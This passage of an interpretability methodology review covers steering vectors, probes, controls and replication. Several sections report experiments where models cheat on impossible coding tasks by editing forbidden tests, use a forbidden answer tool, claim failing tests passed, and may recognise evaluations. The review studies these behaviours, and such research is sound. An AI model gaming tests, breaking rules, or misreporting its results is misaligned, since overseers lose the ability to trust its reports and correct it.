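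The first check was whether task badness follows failure and not just larger numbers. The models read a sentence saying that a fix had failed for the Nth time and that the test run had taken M seconds. Task badness rose with N, levelling off at around ten failures, but did not rise comparably with M.

The main experiments used Qwen3.6-27B on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict each other. The model can pass only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests, which the instructions forbid. The honest response is to report the contradiction. Over the ten turns before the model cheated, the component of its activations along the task badness direction rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of their length, compared with a rise of 0.2 percentage points in runs without cheating. It fell to 0.8% after the model cheated, but stayed at 5.6% in runs where the model kept failing honestly.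 The "desperate" readings in Claude Mythos Preview had followed a similar pattern.

The size of the rise separated 48 cheating runs from 48 non-cheating runs with an AUROC of 0.77. But no fixed level distinguished the two groups, because 73% of the non-cheating runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

Then the researchers subtracted various directions while the model worked on one task, at a strength of a quarter of the activation's length:

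| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None, or a random direction | 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Hard task, but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

The task-badness direction reduced cheating by 58 points, and the desperation direction reduced it by 33. The nostalgia direction reduced it by 14, although neither interpretation connects nostalgia with cheating. Comparing only with random directions would therefore have made the other effects look more specific than they are. The directions for impossible and difficult tasks reduced cheating only slightly more than nostalgia did.

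The ranking comes from a single coding task. On a second task, where the unsteered model cheated 41% of the time, adding the task-badness vector raised the rate to 87% and adding the desperation vector raised it to 83%. Task badness therefore had a clear advantage over desperation only when the researchers subtracted it.

### Splitting mood from task

The task-badness vector was built without emotion words but still overlaps heavily with the emotion vectors, which weakens the result's apparent support for situations over emotions. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split the vector into a part that some combination of their 53 emotion directions can reproduce, which they call mood, and a part at right angles to all of them, which they call task. Mood made up 34% of the vector's squared length, compared with about 1% expected for a random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions.

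They rescaled both parts to the same length and subtracted each one separately. Subtracting the mood part cut cheating to 33%, a larger drop than subtracting the whole vector produced, while subtracting the task part cut it only to 70%. On Peiris's reading, one would expect a larger effect from the part that emotion vectors miss.

The rescaling makes the mood part stronger than it is inside the full vector. Subtracting the full vector at a strength of 0.25 subtracts mood at only $0.25 \times \sqrt{0.34} \approx 0.15$ and task at $0.25 \times \sqrt{0.66} \approx 0.20$. The comparison therefore shows that mood has more effect per unit of length, but not that it accounts for most of the full vector's effect.

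The other reason is that the part named "mood" may include more than emotion. If the 53 emotion directions came from stories like Anthropic's, each one mixes an emotion with the situation it usually occurs in. The split then counts everything that task badness shares with those situations as mood and only the remainder as task, even though the shared part is what is in dispute.

When steered at a strength of 0.25 in either direction, the model always recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy. It mostly kept submitting honest fixes until it ran out of attempts when task badness was subtracted, but gave up on them sooner when task badness was added, and wrote things like "I've been going in circles". Steering therefore changed how the model responded to the impossible task without changing whether it recognised the problem. This is easier to explain if the vector carries something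 like distress than if it carries only a description of the situation.

Stronger steering reversed this pattern. At a strength of 0.5 the model never cheated, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly wrote that a test had passed, even just after a message saying that the test had failed. In runs without cheating, the share of replies to a rejection that pointed out the contradictory tests fell from 99% at a strength of 0.25 to 10% at 0.5. If the model treats a test as already passed, cheating serves no purpose, so the absence of cheating is not evidence of honesty. Benchmarks of general ability would not have revealed the problem, since the score on a set of grade-school maths problems fell by only 5.8 points.

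Subtracting the desperation vector at high strength also interfered with the model's ability to recognise failure. This is some of the most direct evidence for Peiris's view, because a vector that represented only an emotion should not encode whether a test has failed. However, strong steering can disrupt many things at once, so the finding would be more convincing at a strength that did not otherwise impair the model.

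The natural rise before a cheat was also only about a tenth of the dose in the table. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that ordinary changes in task badness probably explain only part of the cheating without steering.

### Other models, other directions

The pattern was less clear in two other models. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, worked on competition problems with access to a function that returned the answer, which it was forbidden to use. Subtracting the task badness direction cut its use of the function from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding the direction did not increase it. Readings were as high when the model failed honestly as when it cheated, so in this model the direction marks failure and does not predict how the model will respond.

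Steering Google's Gemma-4-31B on ImpossibleBench either raised its cheating rate from 42% to 56% or lowered it to 20%. On another benchmark, where the model could open a competitor's work and the rules were ambiguous, steering with the task badness or desperation direction had no effect. The researchers suggest that the direction matters only when a model knows it is breaking a rule. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and nobody has tested it separately.

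Naming a vector after a situation doesn't avoid the naming problem either. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction in Qwen3-8B for whether the model is on the right track, and steering with it changed how confident the model was and how often it backtracked. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues built a version of this axis in their own model and found that its cosine with task badness was near 0, although the names suggest the two are opposites. They point out that the construction methods differ, which Jeong's experiments show can matter a lot, but two nearly unrelated directions still have names that mean roughly "how the task is going".

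### Emotion directions in sentiment classification

In another study from November 2026, *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues built directions for eight emotions, including joy, gratitude, anger and fear, in two small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They built the directions from 7,417 labelled comments, none of them written by a model. They then removed the directions to test whether the models need them to classify a text as positive or negative.

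Removing all eight emotion directions lowered accuracy on 600 tweets by 9.3 and 9.7 percentage points in the two models. Removing random directions spanning the same number of dimensions lowered it by less than one point. But activations have much larger components along the emotion directions than along the random ones, so removing the emotion directions changes the activations more. In the smaller model, it altered 4.66% of their squared length, against 0.77% for the random directions.

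Khan and colleagues corrected for this by removing only part of the emotion component, so that the change was the same size as the one from removing random directions. The partial removal still lowered accuracy more than the random one did, by 2.39 points in the smaller model and 1.10 points in the larger one, or about 14 and 7 tweets out of 600. On film reviews the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

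These effects are small partly because the intervention was small. Removing a fraction $\beta$ of the emotion component changes the squared length by $\beta^2$ times as much as removing all of it. To match the random directions, $\beta$ had to be about $\sqrt{0.77/4.66} \approx 0.41$ in the smaller model and 0.21 in the larger one, so most of the emotion component remained. The study shows that these directions matter more than random ones for their size, at least on tweets, but it doesn't measure how much the models rely on them in total.

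It also can't separate emotion from general positivity and negativity. The emotion directions together accounted for between 41% and 67% of the squared length of a sentiment direction, compared with about 1% for random directions. Joy is positive and anger is negative, so removing the emotion directions also removes much of the sentiment. Khan and colleagues say their results do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism. An emotion vector can thus represent the situation that usually causes the emotion and its general pleasantness, as well as the emotion itself, and a test that involves only one of these will not reveal the others.

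### What each reading now explains

The emotional reading best explains Qwen's behaviour under moderate steering, where the model understood its position equally well but responded differently. It also fits the strong effect of the mood component, although the emotion directions that component is based on may represent situations as well. The situational reading best explains the false reports of passing tests after desperation was strongly subtracted. The task component gives this reading some further support, because it does not overlap with any of the 53 emotion directions yet reduced cheating by 27 points, about twice as much as nostalgia did.

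There is less support for Peiris's stronger claim that the emotion vectors are only a proxy and that something outside them drives the behaviour. In the one experiment that covered anything outside the emotion directions, the part outside them had the weaker effect. That experiment was about cheating after repeated failure, where Peiris expects emotion and situation to overlap most. Her claim about concealment has not been tested.

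The view that emotion vectors track emotions and the view that they track situations may be less opposed than they seem. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argues that the two core functions of emotions are to interpret a situation in light of its context and to reorganise processing across many systems in response. On that account, a representation of "few options left" already performs the first function of desperation. The remaining disagreement is about whether it also performs the second. Showing that it does would require evidence that the vector changes many kinds of processing together, in the ways that desperation would, and a higher rate of cheating is only one such change.

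Williams suggests a third reading, in which the "desperate" vector might represent that somebody in the text is desperate, and steering with it might lead the model to write the assistant as a desperate character. Sofroniew and colleagues found no representations specific to the assistant character. The same vectors respond to the emotions of a user, a person in a story or the assistant. Williams's reading would explain the increase in cheating and blackmail without assuming that the model has an emotional state of its own, although it fits less well with the composed tone in which the steered model cheated.

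## Which held-out tests break the circle?

Testing the "desperate" vector on more stories of the same kind won't show whether it tracks an emotion or a situation, because desperate characters in new stories will usually have few options left too. The same problem affects every feature in this report. The explanations a held-out test can rule out depend on how the new data differ from the elicitation dataset.

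| Test data | What a good score rules out | What could still explain the score |
|---|---|---|
| A random part of the same dataset | Luck in the sample of prompts | Anything the writer did throughout |
| New templates from the same writer | Fixed phrases and layouts | The writer's habits and favourite topics |
| A new writer or generating model | One writer's habits | Stereotypes that both writers share |
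| Data that cross the concept with a confound | That confound | Any confound that nobody crossed |
| Behaviour in a new domain | Cues found only in the old domain | Cues found in both domains |

The tests in the table aren't strictly ranked. A crossed dataset can come from the same writer as the elicitation dataset, and a new domain can contain the same confound as the old one, so passing a combination of tests is stronger evidence than passing any one of them.

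### What new data have revealed

Changing the places and objects in Munigety's GPT-2 prompts hardly weakened the effect of ablating a name unit (0.79 logits on average instead of 0.89), unlike the full rewording described earlier. But when Munigety tried eight new names, none of the ten selected units was the main one for any of them. Three other units were, and one of these was the main unit for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. The selected units had sensible labels but were a poor guide to how the SAE represents names in general.

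Changing the instructions given to a generating model can affect a probe's score far more than drawing a fresh sample. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote five different sets of instructions for each of six test sets, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote 600 training examples from each set of instructions. The best and worst of the five probes differed by 0.01 to 0.23 in AUROC, depending on the test set. Drawing new examples from the same instructions typically moved the score by less than 0.02. This is only indirect evidence about new writers, because the same two models wrote everything and four of the five sets of instructions were deliberately made different. Claude had also read the evaluation examples before writing the instructions, so the test was not fully independent even for the best probe.

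A crossed dataset contains every combination of the concept and the confound, like Devbunova's four groups of prompts. Von Klinski and colleagues instead reversed the usual relation between the two. In one of their tests, the prompt starts with wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, which makes a false answer to the next question more likely than the true one. A probe that tracks how likely the text is will then rank the false answer above the true one. Every probe they took from earlier work failed at least one of their three tests. Reversed data make reliance on a confound obvious, and crossed data also show how much the concept contributes on its own.

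*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that truth probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 in the domain they were trained on. Probes for five kinds of factual truth also worked on one another's data. But a probe trained on sycophantic lies did not transfer to those five, and one trained on another unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28. A probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them, but none of them was new to it. So a failed transfer shows that the probe's direction isn't general, but a more general one may exist.

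### Sixteen pairs and four datasets

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, August 2026) uses an unusually clean design to build a direction for evaluation awareness in six open models from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair contain the same task, but one tells the model it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator, or something similar.

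They then scored the direction on 100 real requests from WildChat, a collection of user chats, and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and repeated this with ten different samples. They used two more benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, only to set a cut-off for a secondary measure of accuracy. In every model, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer.

This design removes the statistical circularity in building the direction, because the 16 pairs share no text with the test data, which come from other writers and other domains. The pairs are also matched in length, style and topic. A high score therefore can't come from quirks of wording shared by the pairs and the test prompts.

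The definitional circularity is only partly resolved. The researchers acknowledge that MASK prompts differ from user chats in topic, style and length, but argue that a direction built from matched pairs is unlikely to reflect those differences. However, the AUROC measures only whether the two sources differ along the direction, and a direction for the word "evaluator" could easily also point slightly towards "formal instructions".

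In one model, Nemotron3-49B, the direction worked in the first few layers and then fell to chance. When the researchers averaged over all tokens instead of using the last one, the AUROC in the middle and late layers was about 0.3, so the direction ranked the MASK prompts as less test-like than the chats. The cut-off set with GSM8K and TruthfulQA gave below-chance accuracy on MASK. The researchers conclude that the sign of the separation depends on the benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with a single representation of being tested.

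The best layer is the one that scored highest on the test data, and picking the best of dozens of layers would raise even a meaningless direction's score. With ten samples, the result is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of prompts, but the AUROC fell below 0.5 in some layers, so the direction's relation to the two sources changes with depth.

The researchers compared their direction with random ones, which averaged about 0.5. Random directions would average 0.5 on any data, because each is as likely to rank tests above chats as below them. Only the spread is informative, and it was narrow, which is somewhat reassuring. A stricter control would flip the sign of the difference in exactly eight of the 16 pairs. There are 6,435 ways to do this, not counting mirror images, which is few enough to compute them all. Exactly half the signs need to flip because, if the 16 differences are nearly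 identical, flipping only five gives a shorter copy of the original direction.

The researchers tried many steering layers and strengths on the same 1,000 MASK prompts and reported the largest effects. On a scale from 0 to 3, the judge's score for evaluation awareness rose by about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B and by 0.7 and 0.2 in two Olmo3 models. With 1,000 prompts, picking the best setting can't explain increases as large as 0.7 or 1.5. A more serious concern is that steering might simply make the model write about evaluators, since the direction comes from sentences about evaluators and the judge checks for statements about evaluation. The researchers compared the direction with random ones for classification and correlation, but not for steering.

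The probe also barely predicted which MASK prompts would lead the unsteered model to mention evaluation. The correlations stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models they were no higher than those for random directions. There was little to predict, since at least 94% of each model's answers scored zero. The researchers conclude that a model can represent a test without saying so. That may be right, but a direction that tracks the source of a prompt would give the same result.

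### Comparing a score with nothing

A probe's score needs a baseline, and 50% is often the wrong one. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned each word a random part of speech and trained probes to predict it, which a probe can do only by memorising each word's label. A small neural network probe reached 97.3% accuracy on the real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the real and random scores selectivity, and it was 4.5 points for the network and 26.0 for the linear probe.

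*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control is unlike real language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control always gives it the same label, so the best possible method is simply to memorise the labels. The gap between the two scores therefore partly reflects the difference between the tasks.

Newer controls can test whether a probe relies on more than a known confound by preserving that confound. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of thought will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves only that cue. The real probes beat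 it by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, and position can't explain those gaps. Shuffling labels within each format could control for format in the same way.

Noël's content-free directions play the same role for a difference of means. They reached 70% to 116% of the published scores for evaluation awareness and beat the real direction in two of the eight combinations of model and prompt layout.

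The comparison also depended on the layout, which the published materials did not specify. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the published score was 0.211 (measured as a distance from 0.5). The content-free directions averaged 0.148 with one layout, about two standard deviations below the published score, and 0.206 with the other, about level with it. None of the four models had a published score at least two standard deviations above the content-free average under both layouts. Noël concludes only that these scores can't show that the published directions have content.

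The comparison with randomised networks that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes gives a p-value, which depends on how many of the $B$ copies score at least as well as the trained network:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

Here $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the trained network's score and $T_b$ is the score of copy $b$. If none of 100 copies matches the trained network's score, $\hat p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applied the test to probes for the sentiment of film reviews in BERT. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the 100 random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were statistically distinguishable from the copies.

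The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is already in the words and survives a pass through random layers. In the paper's test for a map of the world in the small model Pythia-160m, a linear probe could explain about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates from the input vectors alone. To isolate what the later layers add, the control kept those vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The trained model's final layers beat this control.

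Copies of the model with random weights test whether training matters, scrambled labels test whether the meaning of the labels matters, and random directions test whether any direction would do. None of these tests removes a confound. Trained models represent prompt format, and meaningful labels often correlate with it, so a feature that detects format but is named "evaluation awareness" could pass all three.

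*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also asks researchers to state in advance which behaviour and which kinds of explanation they are considering, to report uncertainty, and to say which alternatives remain. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them.

### Choices that leak

Test data can influence a result even if it isn't used to compute the direction. Nguyen and colleagues used the *stages_oversight* items to pick the best layer for each contrast set. Their AUROC of 0.816 comes from those same items, so it is not a held-out score. The choice of layer did not depend on the four deception datasets that they examined afterwards.

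The size of this inflation varies widely. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models trained on brain recordings, found that choosing a layer on the test data instead of separate validation data raised the reported peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. In nine cases, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the model's final output when chosen on the test data, but did worse than the final output when chosen on the validation data.

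For some language-model probes, the choice of layer hardly affects the score. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) chose the best layer on one held-out set and scored it on another, for three concepts in three models. The layer that the study used throughout scored at most 0.006 lower in AUROC. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports negligible bias, but it compares careful selection with a fixed setting, not with picking the best result on the test data, so it gives little evidence of how much the latter would have inflated the scores. Choosing a layer on the test data probably does the most harm when the test set is small and the scores vary a lot between layers.

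Held-out tests matter more for single units than for directions, because there are so many units to choose from. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for the neurons that responded most selectively to a concept. In one representative model, selectivity dropped from about 6 standard deviations on the data used to pick the neurons to about 2 on new data, and several concepts fell below the level for made-up concepts.

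Fixing every setting in advance prevents this kind of leak, but the settings may be poor. Wu and colleagues first steered five Qwen3 models at a layer two-thirds of the way through, with a fixed relative strength. The share of concepts that passed their tests ranged from 25% to 88%, with no clear relation to model size. They then chose the layer and strength using some concepts and scored the others, and the share ranged from 71% to 100%. The two procedures differ in other ways, but someone who tried only the first would have concluded that steering was unreliable.

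Choosing which data to drop can also leak information about the test results. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions on which all three of their models clearly adopted the intended persona. This limits their results to clear cases, but it can't favour any probe because the rule doesn't use the probes' scores. Dropping the prompts on which steering failed would bias the test, because that rule would use the result being tested.

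The instructions given to the judge can also change the result. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the same unsteered answers with two sets of instructions. With the strict set, GPT-5.4 found some awareness of evaluation in 3% to 6% of the answers from the Olmo3 models that had gone through further training. With the looser set, it found some in 57% to 67%. Agreement between the two sets of scores, corrected for chance, was at most 0.09, where 1 is perfect. The researchers could have reported either result if they hadn't checked the answers themselves. They read 80 that the looser version had scored at 75 or more out of 100 and the strict version at zero. Only four explicitly mentioned evaluation, so the strict version was the better one.

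The standard protection is a three-way split. Researchers build the feature on one part of the data, choose the layer, token position, steering strength, exclusions and judge on a second part, and use the third part once, for the final test. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, followed this procedure and fixed its choice of layers before the final test. But its validation data for Qwen contained only two unsafe actions, both from one family of scenarios. The final test is still fair, but the choice of layer must have been close to arbitrary. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose its layer by cross-validation within the training data, keeping both halves of each pair in the same fold, before scoring new datasets.

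With very little data, nested cross-validation can replace the three-way split. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used it for a probe with only 100 prompts and activations of 8,192 numbers. The procedure has two loops:

1. Split the prompts into five groups and set one aside.
2. Within the other four groups, run a second cross-validation to choose the probe's settings.
3. Train the probe with those settings on the four groups and score it on the fifth.
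4. Repeat until every group has served as the test group.

The study then shuffled the labels and reran everything 200 times at each layer, which gives the scores to expect when the labels mean nothing.

Writing down predictions in advance helps only if they could fail. One of Munigety's hypotheses was that the name units are necessary for the behaviour, contribute to it, or merely correlate with it, which covers nearly every possible result. Noël wrote down two predictions about the later model families before looking at the data, and one of them, that the prompt layout would matter more in larger models, was wrong.

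### How many observations are a thousand prompts?

The evaluation set in *KinyaMed* (2026) has 17,942 rows, all made from nine sentences. If a model has learned something about one of those sentences, that affects about two thousand rows. A confidence interval calculated from the rows estimates how much the score would change with more variations of the same nine sentences, but most people want to know how much it would change with nine different sentences.

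Survey statisticians have a formula for this. As *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains, $n$ prompts in groups of $m$ are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent prompts, where $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same group. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand prompts are worth:

| Templates | Prompts from each | Effective number |
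|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 182 |
| 500 | 2 | 667 |

If results on prompts from the same template are almost perfectly correlated, a thousand of those prompts provide little more evidence than one. Researchers can't estimate this correlation from a dataset with only one template, so they can't detect the problem from their results.

The remedy is to treat each template, with all its variations, as one unit when splitting the data and when calculating uncertainty. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does this for most of its measurements, grouping each prompt with its paraphrases and every answer to them. For one measurement, counting each row separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold. Sampling several answers to each prompt improves the estimate for that prompt but does not increase the number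 of prompts in the sample.

### A plan for a flattery feature

Suppose a team wants to claim that a "flattery" feature makes a model overrate its users' work. They define flattery as praise the work doesn't deserve.

The team's contrast set has 400 weak short stories, each with a flattering reply and an honest one. One language model wrote all the stories and replies from 40 templates. The team computes a difference of means at every layer, then uses another 200 pairs, from 20 new templates, to choose the layer and token position. They then freeze both choices and write down their predictions.

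The final test of the name has 200 scenarios. People wrote half of them, and a model that had written none of the earlier data wrote the rest. Each scenario has a good version and a flawed version of an essay or piece of code, and each version gets a praising reply and a critical one of about the same length. This gives 800 texts but only 200 observations, one per scenario.

| | Praising reply | Critical reply |
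|---|---|---|
| Flawed work | Flattery | Honest criticism |
| Good work | Deserved praise | Unfair criticism |

The team measures how far each text's activation lies along the feature, in standard deviations. It then calculates the praise gap, which is the average for praising replies minus the average for critical ones, separately for flawed and good work. A flattery feature should have a large gap for flawed work and almost none for good work. A feature for praise in general should have the same gap for both. A feature for false statements should have a positive gap for flawed work and a negative one for good work, because praise of flawed work is false and so is criticism of good work.

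The test needs unfair criticism to rule out a direction that merely adds up "praise" and "flawed work". Such a direction would score higher on flattery than on either deserved praise or honest criticism, so it would look like a flattery feature. Only comparing deserved praise with unfair criticism would show that the gap between its scores for praise and criticism is just as large for good work as for flawed work. The team therefore decides in advance to drop the name "flattery" if the gap for good work is more than half the gap for flawed work.

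The team tests the causal claim on mathematics, which does not appear in the elicitation dataset. The model gives each of 300 flawed solutions a mark out of ten, once when the user claims the solution as their own and once when the user says a stranger wrote it. The extra marks for the user's own work measure flattery without a judge. The team predicts that ablating the feature will at least halve this difference. Ablating a general praise feature might lower both marks, but it should leave the difference about the same.

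There are three controls:

- The team builds 200 content-free directions by flipping the sign of half the pair differences, and each goes through the same choice of layer and token position.
- They build a rival direction for praise from praising and critical replies to good stories, and ablate it in the same way.
- They train a word counter to tell flattery from deserved praise. If it succeeds on held-out scenarios, the replies differ in wording and the team has to rewrite them before looking at the feature's scores.

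Here are two invented sets of results. In both, the feature beats all 200 content-free directions on new stories.

| | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on a random split of the stories | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Praise gap, flawed work | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Praise gap, good work | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| AUROC, flattery against deserved praise | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Extra marks for the user's own solution | 1.2 | 1.2 |
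| The same, after ablating the feature | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| The same, after ablating the rival direction | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With 200 scenarios, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps is about 0.14, if the four texts in a scenario vary independently. The difference of 1.4 in result A is therefore far too large to be due to chance, but the difference of 0.1 in result B could easily be.

Result A supports both the name and the claim that the model needs the feature to overrate users' work, at least for essays, code and mathematics. But a feature for tact, meaning reluctance to hurt the user's feelings, could give the same numbers. The team would need another crossed dataset to separate tact from flattery.

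In result B, the team has found a praise feature. The contrast set contained only weak stories, so praise and flattery always changed together, and the difference of means picked up the praise. The random split could not reveal this, which is why the first row is the same in both columns. The model may still represent flattery in another direction. The team could look for it by taking the praise difference for flawed work and subtracting the praise difference for good work. If they built the direction from the current scenarios, they would need new ones to test it.

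A mixed result is also quite likely. If the praise gaps looked like those in result A but ablation left the extra marks at 1.1, the results would still support the feature's name, but not the claim that the model needs the feature.

### When the full plan is too much

Crossing a concept with a confound produces some strange texts. People rarely criticise good code harshly, and flat-earthers rarely explain that the Earth is round, as the persona has to in one of von Klinski and colleagues' tests. A feature that works well on ordinary text might fail on such examples because they are odd. It therefore helps to report results on both natural and crossed samples, and to check whether the failures are concentrated in the strangest group. If a concept and a confound almost never appear without each other in practice, a detector for the confound may be fine for monitoring, as long as nobody uses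 its name as evidence about what the model represents.

Held-out tests usually take little computing time. Noël's main experiments, on ten models, took about six hours on one consumer graphics card. Many controls can reuse stored activations, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several kinds of randomised network need at most one extra pass through the model. Writing 200 good scenarios by hand takes much longer, and so does finding people who didn't work on the original prompts.

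Exploratory work doesn't need all of this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts research that aims to generate hypotheses, and a researcher who uses 50 prompts to find an interesting unit should be able to publish the finding that week. The researcher should call the unit a candidate, describe the prompts that activated it, and say that nobody has tested it on prompts from another source.

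## How often do published claims survive independent replication?

Nobody knows how often claims that an internal feature causes a model's behaviour survive independent tests, because nobody has tested a representative sample. Researchers have tested only individual claims, and the results depend heavily on what they changed. Some reran the original analysis, some repeated the method on new data or another model, and some tested the same idea by a different method.

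### What a repeat can find

Rerunning the same code on the same data can reveal calculation errors, but not a confound in the elicitation dataset. If the original direction was $c + m$, a mixture of the concept $c$ and the confound $m$, the rerun will return $c + m$ again.

In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) extracted the emotion vectors of Google's Gemma 2 27B a second time. The new vectors matched those from the earlier replication in all 24 checks, to about nine decimal places. For that earlier study, Hollowell had also asked a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.8 to refute every headline number it could recompute from the released files, and it refuted none of them. A reader can therefore trust the arithmetic, but all these checks would still have succeeded if the stories had confused desperation with having no way out.

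Noël scored Archit Manek's published directions for evaluation awareness and came within 0.002 of the reported values for three of the four Qwen models. The scores are reproducible, but it is unclear what they measure because a word counter can separate the test items almost perfectly.

Reruns are still worth doing. To get this close, Noël had to work out several details missing from the published descriptions. Layers and test items also seem to be swapped in two of the released score files. The files reproduce the published figure only if the apparent swap is left uncorrected. The direction of the published trend with model size depends on which version the researchers intended, and Noël has asked them.

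Repeating the method on another model shows that a finding isn't specific to one model, but it does little to rule out a confound, because the new model processes the same confounded text. New prompts help only if they separate the confound from the concept.

Replicating a claim with a different method is more likely to expose a confound, because the new method usually doesn't share the original's flaws. It may have other flaws, though, so when the two results disagree, either could be wrong.

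### Emotion vectors in Gemma

For the first replication, Hollowell used the published prompt to have Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set of stories as large as the original. Hollowell read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly conveyed the intended emotion. Hollowell followed the rest of the original procedure wherever it was described, but studied the activations of Gemma 2 27B instead of Claude's.

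The main axis along which the 171 vectors differ correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of pleasantness (valence), compared with 0.81 in Claude. Only 45 of the emotions have ratings, and the 95% interval around 0.72 runs from 0.54 to 0.85, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The second axis correlated at 0.67 with ratings of arousal, compared with 0.66 in Claude.

Despite that close match, Hollowell does not class arousal as replicated. One of the study's criteria was that an axis should stay in place when the set of emotions or the layer changes. With random subsets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second axis about two-thirds of the time, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. Arousal also appeared as a separate axis only in the later layers.

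Hollowell's follow-up covered six Gemma 2 models, three sizes with and without chat training. The correlations were 0.71 to 0.78 for valence and 0.36 to 0.67 for arousal. This time a model passed if both correlations were statistically significant and the arousal correlation was weaker than the valence correlation. All six passed. Gemma 2 27B had the same vectors as before, so its arousal result meets one reasonable definition of replication but not another.

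Using Gemma removes one source of circularity. In the original study, Claude wrote the stories and the vectors came from Claude's activations, so the vectors might have reflected Claude's reaction to its own writing habits. But Claude also wrote the new stories, from the same prompt, and the desperate characters in them probably still have few options. The replication therefore can't show whether the vectors track emotions or situations.

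Hollowell also tested another confound, word choice, by building vectors from the fixed input vector of each word in the stories, without running the network. The main axis still correlated with valence at 0.48, and at 0.48 to 0.51 across the six models of the follow-up. Much of the valence result may therefore come from happy stories containing pleasant words. Arousal, which replicated less securely, reached only 0.12 to 0.18 in this test, so word choice explains it less well.

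Changing the stories can greatly affect the results. Hollowell reports that van der Ben and colleagues applied a similar method to two other models and got arousal correlations of 0.17 to 0.21 with one collection of stories and 0.41 to 0.45 with another.

Hollowell did not steer with the vectors, so did not test the claim that they cause behaviour. The closest work to a causal replication is by Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, who found that subtracting a desperation direction made Qwen cheat less and adding it made Qwen cheat more. They also found that the direction makes the words "despair", "panic" and "helpless" more likely, which is some evidence that it represents desperation. But this shows only that the direction is connected to emotional vocabulary, which is common in stories about people with no way out.

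### The coffee unit and the coffin

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that SAEs find interpretable units in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and that researchers can use these units to steer the model. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce this in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They had no access to Claude's activations, so they used Llama 3.1 8B and a public collection of SAEs with about 32,000 units for each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the units' labels.

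The replication reproduced the basic result. A unit labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on words about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and it fired more strongly the more closely a sentence related to coffee. When the researchers steered with it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

Other units had misleading labels. One labelled "references to coffee" fired on "coff" wherever it appeared, including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed this unit and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, it wrote "casket" where it had written "coffin". The unit has a precise, repeatable effect, but its label is wrong. A unit for Morocco similarly fired on "morsel" and "morals", and one for exposure to hazards fired on the exposure setting of a camera.

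Ronge and colleagues also found steering fragile. A unit for coffee and health changed the model's stated favourite drink to coffee at a strength of 5 and to hot tea at 6. At 8, the model's grammar began to deteriorate. A tennis unit changed its stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A unit for "pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as its example of a bird at every strength tried.

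Each of these steering examples is a single, randomly sampled continuation, and small changes can lead to a different text, so the switch to soccer may mean very little. The coffin result is more reliable because a unit's response to a fixed text involves no sampling, and the steering result agreed with that response.

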